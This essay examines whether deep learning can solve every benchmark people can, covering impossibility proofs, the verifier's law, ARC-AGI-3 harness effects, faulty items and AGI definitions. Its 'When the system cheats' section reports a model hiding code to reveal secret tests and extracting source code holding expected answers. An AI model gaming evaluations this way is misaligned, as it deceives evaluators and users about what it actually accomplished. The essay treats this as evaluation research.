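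The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of bit strings, and each string is labelled 0 or 1. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades without success. Nearly all experts believe that no such method exists.

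Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Run the learning method several times on samples, which gives several programs.
3. Try each program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best one clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

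The learning method is bound to find something better than chance before long if a perfect short program exists, and can't if none does. Ingenia therefore gets the right answer quickly in both cases, which is supposed to be impossible, so the fast learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system produced in the next few decades will differ from people in an enormous number of situations, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They apply the result to single abilities too, such as language and perception. If they are right, a trained system will always fail a strict enough test of human-likeness.

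### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that D changes its meaning during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Ingenia, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

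He illustrates the mistake with ImageNet. If one replaces "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "the name of the object", the mathematics doesn't change, and the proof would show that no network can learn to name the objects, though networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a task that can be programmed in one line of code.

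Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. Chess players make legal moves, for example, so a model of their play can leave out almost everything else. Guerzhoy compares the claim to the familiar mistake of assuming that a particular logic puzzle is hard because some puzzles of its type are. Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions is NP-hard in general, but if every condition involves only two of the values, a computer can solve even a huge puzzle quickly.

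Van Rooij and colleagues say that because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy's objection also defeats this claim. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but she must handle any distribution, which may make her task much harder.

One way to try to save the proof is to find human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages with a *one-time pad*, a secret list of random numbers that they use only once, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the pad. Guerzhoy grants this but doesn't find the problem interesting. It also fails the condition about people, because a human eavesdropper couldn't predict the text either. The complicated procedures that people carry out with pen and paper might be a better candidate. But these procedures may be easy to learn if the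 training data include the intermediate steps, and someone has probably written code for the ones people actually use.

Guerzhoy is right about the logic. The theorem shows that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Language models also provide evidence against the broader conclusion. Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance, and a language model does far better than chance at predicting the next word of a human text from tens of thousands of candidates. This suggests that human writing is one of the learnable distributions, though it doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as situations become more complex.

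The dispute is also about behaving like a person, which most benchmarks don't require. A chess program that beats everyone would get full marks on a test of winning at chess, even though it plays in a way that no person does.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can reproduce human behaviour. Proving that it can or can't would require a mathematical description of the situations people face and how they respond, which nobody has.

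### The argument that checkable tasks get solved

Since theory leaves the matter open, people who expect deep learning to solve every benchmark rely on an argument about training. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the best-known version. He starts from the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. His "verifier's law" then holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means five things:

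- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank solutions, so that a slightly better one gets a slightly better mark.

A builder can often improve these conditions by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and with a good set of test cases, nobody has to read through a program to check it.

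Wei explains how a verifier leads to progress, and Yao's essay *The Second Half* explains why the same method now works on so many tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and training makes the choices behind the good attempts more likely. For years this worked mostly on single games, because each system started with no knowledge and had to reach its first success by chance. In Yao's account, training on a huge amount of text supplied the missing knowledge. A model that has read how people fix bugs will sometimes fix one on its first attempt, and reasoning in words before it acts helps it apply what it has read to a new case. The tasks that *The Second Half* credits to this one recipe include software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a computer with mouse and keyboard.

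Together, Wei and Yao suggest an argument for claim (b), that for each fixed benchmark, some later system solves it. Every benchmark needs a verifier, a similar verifier can reward a model in training, and the recipe uses those rewards to improve the model's skill.

Whether Wei's law holds depends on what "possible" means. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is very easy to verify, but nobody expects AI to do it. If "possible" means "feasible in practice", this example doesn't contradict the law, but the law then needs an independent way to tell which tasks are feasible. Requiring that people can do the task provides one, since a task that people can do is certainly feasible.

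Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. The second claim overstates the record, as the counts of saturated benchmarks showed. He also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, which leaves hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The record would therefore look much the same if AI were solving both kinds of task equally fast.

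Two examples from Epoch AI's podcast suggest that a good verifier isn't enough. A program can check the answer to a chess puzzle instantly, but Burnham said that language models had made halting progress on Epoch's chess puzzles, presumably because developers cared less about them. Adamczewski was puzzled by RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that, much like MirrorCode, has precise goals and constant feedback. He had the impression that AI systems still weren't far ahead of people on all of it. These examples count against the idea that ease of training is simply proportional to ease of checking, though they don't show a permanent limit.

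### Where the argument has trouble

If a system never succeeds, the verifier has nothing to reward. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8⁵⁰), so it will probably learn nothing from 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will succeed about once in 13 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. A model could become that reliable by practicing on shorter tasks. Rare rewards may therefore keep scores near zero for years and then quite suddenly stop being an obstacle. This would help explain why scores on some benchmarks in the study by Ott and colleagues stayed flat for so long before jumping.

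Rewards can be rare because a task is long, or because success depends on a single idea and a system that lacks it gets no credit for coming close. The open Erdős conjectures may be like this second kind. Practice on easier problems still helps, but nobody can say in advance how much.

A benchmark builder can choose tasks that are cheap enough to judge once but too expensive to practise on, because a test needs far fewer judgments than training does. Suppose a professional charges $50 to judge one piece of work. Judging 240 projects, the number in the Remote Labor Index, would cost $12,000, while a million judgments for training would cost $50 million. The largest AI companies could afford that, however, and they could also train a second model to imitate the judges.

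Practice at physical tasks is harder to speed up. Having a robot cook a million dinners to learn to cook would cost too much, and a simulated kitchen only helps if the simulated food behaves like real food. Wei thinks fast repetition is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. A person can learn to cook from a few hundred meals and some advice. If networks always needed far more practice than people, a test of learning an unfamiliar physical skill from a few attempts might last a very long time. Such tests are probably the most promising candidates for a durable benchmark, though there is no theoretical reason that networks must always learn slowly.

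Suppose two judges compare pairs of short stories and agree on 70% of the pairs. If one story in each pair really is better, and the judges make independent errors at the same rate, each judge is right about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). Even a perfect critic would then agree with either judge on only about 82% of pairs. A developer can reduce this noise by paying for more judges.

Adding more judges doesn't help if they disagree because their tastes differ, since then there is no correct answer for the system to learn. But it is also unclear what it would mean for a person to pass such a test. At best, one could measure whether readers like the system's stories as often as they like a good writer's, and a system could reach that standard.

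Benchmark builders can sometimes replace a vague judgment with several precise ones. According to Burnham, APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in law, consulting and banking, marks work against a detailed list of points, such as whether a legal memo identifies the clause that a data breach violated. A language model checks each point. Precise points make a benchmark easier to mark and, for the same reason, easier to train on. A model trained on such a list may also learn to satisfy it without writing a memo that a client would want.

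Some ideas take years to test. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A developer with enough money could test thousands of diets at once, but each round of trials would still take as long. A benchmark of such questions would frustrate its builder too, since a system that took it in 2026 might get its score in 2036, long after its developer had replaced it.

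People, too, learn slowly from outcomes like these. A doctor who gives good advice about diet has mostly learned it from trials other people ran, and a model can learn from the same trials. On open questions, the doctor's advice may be no better than the model's.

These obstacles could delay a solution by years or decades, but none of them is a reason why every future network must fail at a task that people can learn.

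### Collecting a system's failures

A benchmark can stay unsolved if its builders keep searching for new questions that people get right and the latest system gets wrong, as Dynabench's builders do.

For any single system, one can even write a question it must get wrong, without searching for one. A system called X can be asked, "Will X answer 'no' to this question?" If X answers "yes", the correct answer was "no", and vice versa. A bystander who sees X's reply can answer correctly. So claim (c), that every system fails some test, is trivially true. But if a person's name replaces X, that person must fail, while a network that is given the person's reply can answer correctly. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley used a sentence of this kind in 1962 against an earlier version of Penrose's argument.

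An honest search for failures is more informative because it may find none. If people need ten attempts to find one question the system gets wrong, a new set of 1,000 such questions takes 10,000 attempts. If the system improves until it gets only one question in 10,000 wrong, a set of the same size takes ten million attempts. At five minutes each, that is more than 400 years of full-time work, and at that failure rate many of the apparent failures would be mistakes in the answer key. The number of attempts per failure would itself be a useful score.

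Burnham favours something similar on a small scale. He suggested on the podcast that a contest to find things AI obviously can't do could run about every four months, since a big jump in ability seems to come about every 18 months. That would be a good way to notice the next jump, but it wouldn't produce a test that deep learning can never solve. Each set of questions is a separate benchmark, and a later system may solve every set. The contests can continue only while people still find failures, and whether people always will is the original question.

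### Scores with no upper limit

Other benchmark builders set no maximum score. Epoch AI's newsletter recommends optimisation tasks, where a system can always try to improve on the best result so far. AlgoTune measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs, and ALE-Bench sets programming problems where the aim is to find as good a solution as possible. In PostTrainBench, the system has to improve another AI model by further training. Adamczewski suggested a similar practical task, making the compiler for the Rust programming language faster, since programmers often complain that it is slow.

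Most of these scores do have an upper limit, but nobody knows where it is. Wei mentions the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931. It can't go below √11, or about 3.317, because the outer hexagon must have at least the area of the 11 inside it. The best possible answer is somewhere between 3.317 and 3.931. Once several systems have found it, they will all tie, and the benchmark will be saturated even though nobody set a maximum score. Similarly, a program's running time can't fall below zero, and PostTrainBench scores can't exceed 100% because they average marks on other tests.

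A contest between players comes closer to having no limit, since a chess rating can keep rising as long as the player keeps beating opponents. But the best chess programs have been stronger than any person for about twenty years. Under the most common meaning of "solved", a score above the human baseline, they have solved chess even though their ratings can still rise. An open-ended score is useful to developers because it can keep ranking AI systems after they have overtaken people, but it doesn't identify anything that people can do and deep learning can't.

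## How much of a score comes from the design of the test?

Theory does not settle whether deep learning can solve every test that people can, so the evidence has to come from scores on actual tests. But a score depends on the test's design as well as on the system. Evaluators decide what earns credit, what the system may remember, what counts as cheating and which people to compare it with. Changing one of these decisions can make the same system look incapable or expert.

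### Counting moves instead of solved levels

The simplest way to score a video game would be to count the levels that the player finishes. In ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, ARC Prize also counts the moves. A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero, and a finished one scores:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the number of moves a person needed and a is the number the AI system needed. The score can't exceed 1.15, or 115%. This version of the formula is from *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program to get its results. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* has the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.

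Suppose a person finishes a level in 10 moves:

| AI system's moves | Level score | Plain count |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 115% | Solved |
| 10 | 100% | Solved |
| 12 | 69% | Solved |
| 20 | 25% | Solved |
| 50 | 4% | Solved |
| 100 | 1% | Solved |

The score in the last row can't occur on the official leaderboard. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has made five times as many moves as the human standard, so a system that needed 100 moves would score zero.

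Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose system A finishes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as a person on each. System B plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person but never finishes the fourth. A scores 25% and B scores 40%, even though A solved 100% of the levels and B solved 60%.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize blind trial and error, which takes many moves, because it wants to measure how quickly a player understands a new game. That is a sensible thing to measure, but squaring also means that a system that needs many moves to finish levels can score near zero, just like one that can't finish them.

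The rules have also changed since the benchmark's release in March 2026. At that time, h was the second-best result among ten players and the cap was 100%, as The Decoder reported. By April, h was the *upper median* of the people who had finished the level, which means third place out of five. If five people took 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 moves, h rises from 12 to 15, and the score of a system that took 20 moves rises from 36% to 56%. Claude Opus 4.6's published score doubled from 0.25% to 0.50% between the two versions, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules should normally raise scores, so something else must have changed too.

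### What the model remembers between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model playing the same games in different harnesses.

In ARC Prize's *Standard harness*, the model loses its private reasoning after every move but keeps a record of earlier moves and any notes it wrote in its replies. OpenAI examined the official harness in July and found that it deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen in these games has 4,096 cells, so the history can hold about 42 screens at most. On a long level, the harness can delete the record of the model's first experiments before the model has finished.

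The *Provider Adapter harness* uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form outsiders can't read. When the history gets too long, the developer's software condenses it instead of deleting the earliest part.

ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

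| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60 |

The two famous figures therefore differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. The runs with the Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less, at about $17,000 to $19,000 each, compared with about $26,000 to $48,000 with the Standard harness. More reasoning effort raises scores a great deal in the Standard harness, presumably because the model has to work the game out again before each move.

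Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra had no private reasoning to preserve in that test, so how the harness handles long histories may matter more for Astra than preserved reasoning does.

OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that it trains and sells its models with these features, so a harness without them tests a system that its customers don't use. In OpenAI's own experiment, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. With the two memory features, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text.

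ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. François Chollet argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special handling on a new task, since ordinary people don't. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize now uses the two harnesses to answer different questions and reports their results separately.

OpenAI has the better argument when models are compared with people. A human player remembers what she was thinking a move ago, and the memory features are useful in any long task, not just in these games. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models because it is the same for all of them, although it may handicap some more than others. Scores from the two setups shouldn't be compared with each other. According to TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came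 from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

OpenAI also changed its announcement shortly before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. The first figure matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort and the second is close to its run at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the difference between the two runs could be luck. According to R&D World, the finding that Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels comes from the maximum-effort run, not the high-effort run that scored 99.9%.

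### Harnesses made for particular games

Memory features are general, but people can also design a harness for a particular test. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, researchers at Duke University built one using three of its public games. It let a model run Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves, and the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people needed.

ARC Prize then tried the harness on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked on, although The Decoder describes TR87 as a known game. The harness apparently carried over to TR87 but not to BP35, although ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar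 games. With results this far apart, an average over a few games would be a poor guide to the score on the next one.

The 97.1% also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screens and control the game, so its 0% without the harness didn't mean it lacked those abilities.

NVIDIA later reported a perfect score for its own harness on all 25 public games (183 levels). TNW identifies the model as Claude Opus 5 and contrasts the result with the 30.2% that the model scored without NVIDIA's harness. But the 30.2%, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), is for private games, so the two scores differ in both harness and games. Perfect scores on the public games are also not very informative, because ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying the moves of human players.

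### When the system cheats

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a range of software tasks, runs the system on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the system's success rate against task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

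| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It cheats in four, and of the other six it succeeds in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore below 16 hours under the first rule, above 16 hours under the second, and exactly 16 hours under the third.

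Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks, which is partly why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

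METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of competing models. It also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator might change the horizon under all three rules by stating more clearly what is forbidden.

### Faulty items

When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made the right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. As AI systems improved, their scores would have levelled off just below 58%, as if deep learning had reached a limit in mathematics.

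The real errors were probably not all of that kind, but they clearly lowered scores. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 went from about 17 of 48 problems to about 30 of 41 after the revision. Even if it had failed all seven withdrawn problems, removing them would have raised its score only from 35% to 41%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems before and solved them all afterwards, it would have reached 29 of 41. The model must therefore have solved nearly all the corrected problems, unless it also had better luck or better settings the second time. This may be because some errors were found when strong models kept giving an answer that disagreed with the key.

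Faulty items can raise scores as well as lower them. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, are faulty. If those tasks were impossible, no system could score above about 70%, but the best reported score on the public tasks is 80.3%. Assuming the estimate holds for the public tasks, the best system must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones, even if it solved every sound one. The score alone doesn't show whether it guessed what a vague description left out, reproduced the original fix from memory, or passed tests lenient enough to accept a wrong fix.

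### Did Apple's puzzles show a limit on reasoning?

The best-known dispute about impossible items began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

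The models solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, they also began to reason for less time, although they could have continued. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit.

Within days, Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the AI model Claude as co-author. He later wrote that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. One was that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model can write. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, could write at most 64,000 tokens.

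| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at about 10 per move | Chance of no mistake, if each move is right 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

The objection is right for 13 disks or more, but it doesn't explain why the collapse came at around ten disks, where a full answer would still have fitted easily. The last column suggests another explanation, which is that the test requires a perfect list of moves. A model that makes one error in 200 moves, however large the tower, would usually solve five disks and almost never solve ten, so a small, constant error rate would look like a sudden loss of ability.

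Lawsen's other serious objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle. Several clients, each with a bodyguard, have to cross in a small boat, and no client may be with someone else's bodyguard unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. These cases were worthless, but they don't explain all the poor results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 crossings.

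Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote one. Defenders of the Apple paper could answer that such programs are common on the web, so a model may have reproduced one from its training data. Gary Marcus added that it doesn't matter if people also make mistakes on tall towers, because we expect a machine to carry out a simple procedure reliably.

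Later experiments gave each side some support. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, to remove the problem of length, models still struggled at about eight disks. On river crossings that had a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, though a boat that holds four people makes the puzzle easy at any size. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across.

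In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They asked a small, cheap language model for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer had come up sufficiently more often than any other. They told the model which strategy to follow, so the result shows that a deep learning system can follow a strategy extremely reliably, but not that it can discover the strategy itself.

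The Apple experiment showed that the models of early 2025 couldn't carry out a long procedure in one go without mistakes. But a different harness was enough to overcome this weakness on the Tower of Hanoi, so it wasn't a fundamental limit of deep learning.

### Which people set the standard?

The human baseline on ARC-AGI-2 is 100% if it counts every task that at least one person solved, and 60% if it is the average person's score. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, so it was far better than people by the lower baseline but still behind them by the higher one.

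The 100% is partly a result of how ARC Prize selects the tasks. For example, it keeps an ARC-AGI-3 game only if at least two of its ten testers finish it. Suppose every player has a 30% chance of finishing any given game. About 85% of the games will then have at least two testers who finish. Once ARC Prize discards the other 15%, people have solved 100% of the benchmark, although each person would finish only 30% of the games on average.

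This baseline is much like pass@10 for people, since one success in several tries is nearly enough. Comparing it with a single run of an AI system favours the people. It is still the right baseline for showing that a task is humanly possible, which matters for the claim that people can do something deep learning can't. The average human score is the right baseline for judging whether a system is as good as a typical person.

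Even the average human score depends on the scoring rule. In ARC-AGI-3, unfinished levels earn nothing and extra moves lower the score. OpenAI used ARC Prize's records of human play to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under this rule. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on those games, about four-fifths of the average tester's score.

Astra's 62.7% is not directly comparable with the same 48%, because Astra played the semi-private games rather than the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Until it is clear whether the public or semi-private games are harder, the comparison could favor either side.

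### What to report with a score

To compare two scores, a reader needs to know what else differed between the two tests. For Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3, the main conditions fit in a short table:

| Condition | 99.9% | 62.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 55 semi-private games | The same |
| Scoring rule | Squared ratio of moves, at most 115% per level | The same |
| Human standard | Upper median of people who finished the level | The same |
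| Harness | Provider Adapter | Standard |
| Reasoning effort | High | Maximum |
| Number of runs | One | One |
| Cost | $18,817 | $26,098 |

For other tests, the report needs a few more rows. If the builders have corrected or withdrawn items, the report should name the version and estimate how many faulty items remain. If the system can cheat, the report should state how often it did and how the evaluator counted those attempts. It should also list the tools the system could use and any limit on time, moves or output length, since a system that failed because it reached a limit might have succeeded with a higher one.

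Evaluators should also report the exact prompt. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that a model trained on one layout of questions and answers may do very badly on another, and that even spacing can change a score. On multiple-choice tests, some evaluators let the model write an answer, while others only compare the probabilities it gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D", and the two methods can produce different scores.

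Companies that revise a published score should also state what changed, as Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested, according to TNW. Fortune found that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, 87.8% on a mathematics test. About three hours later the figure was 78%, and by the next day it was 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that scores can vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the run.

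## What does solving a benchmark show about intelligence?

Even if an evaluator reports every condition under which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, people can disagree about what the score means. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which designed the games and ran the test, declined to say so. Both accepted the score but disagreed about the test's construct validity, which here means how well the games measure general intelligence.

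### From items to abilities

A perfect score on the invented pen problems shows only that the system solved those thousand problems. Anyone who concludes that it can solve any packing problem, that it understands arithmetic or that it is intelligent needs a reason to think that its success carries over to other tasks.

Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no finite benchmark can support the widest of these conclusions. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things found on walls, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

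A benchmark has a limited number of items, while an ability such as understanding language covers an open-ended range of situations. The items might still represent the ability if the builders chose them systematically, from a theory of what the ability consists of. Raji and colleagues found that the builders of GLUE and ImageNet, two of the best-known benchmarks, relied largely on what was available. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them partly by licensing, file format and how much room they left for improvement. ImageNet's creators took their categories from an existing English word database. About 45% of the photographs in the 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India.

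People drew broad conclusions from these tests anyway. In January 2021 Microsoft said that its DeBERTa model had passed "an important milestone toward general AI" by beating the human baseline on SuperGLUE.

The argument needs more than the fact that benchmarks are finite. A driving test is finite too, and it still helps predict how a person will drive on other roads. We trust it partly because we have long experience with people who passed. We don't have that experience with a new kind of machine, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A chess grandmaster can also learn to drive, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

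The criticism of how builders choose benchmark items is stronger and still applies to many benchmarks. But in 2021, researchers usually trained a separate version of a model for each task in GLUE. By 2026, a single model could do well on mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games without separate training for each. Doing well on all three is better evidence of breadth than any one score, though developers may have trained the model on all three kinds of task.

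### Chollet's definition

François Chollet proposed a different target in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can buy skill, either by building knowledge into a system or by giving it enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what the learner knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. In simplified form:

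intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

"Skill" is the level the learner reaches. "Difficulty" is how much the test cases differ from the training cases. It is 0 if the solution to the training cases already covers the test, and 1 if that solution is no help. Prior knowledge and experience count only if they are relevant to the task.

Suppose a person and a network both learn a card game well enough to win 80% of their matches, and the difficulty is 0.5 for both. The other numbers below are also invented:

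| Learner | Skill | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Network | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

They play equally well, but the person scores eight times as high on this one task. The network's experience is above 1 because it received the same useful information many times before retaining it.

Nobody can use Chollet's full formula to measure a real system, because it defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience through the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. He designed ARC as a practical substitute. Its puzzles rely on basic ideas that almost all people have and that developers may build into their systems, so that people and systems start with roughly equal prior knowledge.

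ARC Prize defines AGI in a related way, as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. On ARC-AGI-3, it measured efficiency by counting moves. Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than people who solved the games, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The move count covers only the experience Astra gained inside each game. The formula also counts relevant practice before the test, which outsiders can't measure for Astra. The people also had decades of experience, and many of them had played video games for years.

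A company that wants its accounts done may not care how many examples the system needed to learn accounting. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in similarly practical terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be a very inefficient learner by Chollet's standard.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

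Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This criterion avoids the problem of measuring experience.

If ordinary people can do a task that an AI system can't, the system lacks a skill they have. That rules out AGI under ARC Prize's definition, which requires every skill a person can acquire. But the examiner must check that the system failed because it lacks that skill. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed one ARC-AGI-3 game completely until it ran in a different harness. Similarly, a blind person would fail every puzzle presented only as a picture, but that wouldn't show that she lacked general intelligence.

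Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the benchmark wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't while the benchmark remained unsolved. By this rule, the conclusion about Astra depends on the harness. Its 62.7% score in the Standard harness leaves the benchmark unsolved and implies that Astra is not AGI, but its 99.9% score in the Provider Adapter harness leaves the question open.

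Failing to find a task that a system can't do proves less than finding one, because the result depends on where people looked and for how long. Suppose examiners draw 1,000 tasks at random from a large pool of easy ones, and the system succeeds on all of them. If it failed on a share p of the pool, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the examiners can be fairly confident that the system fails on less than about 0.3% of the pool, but they learn nothing about tasks outside it.

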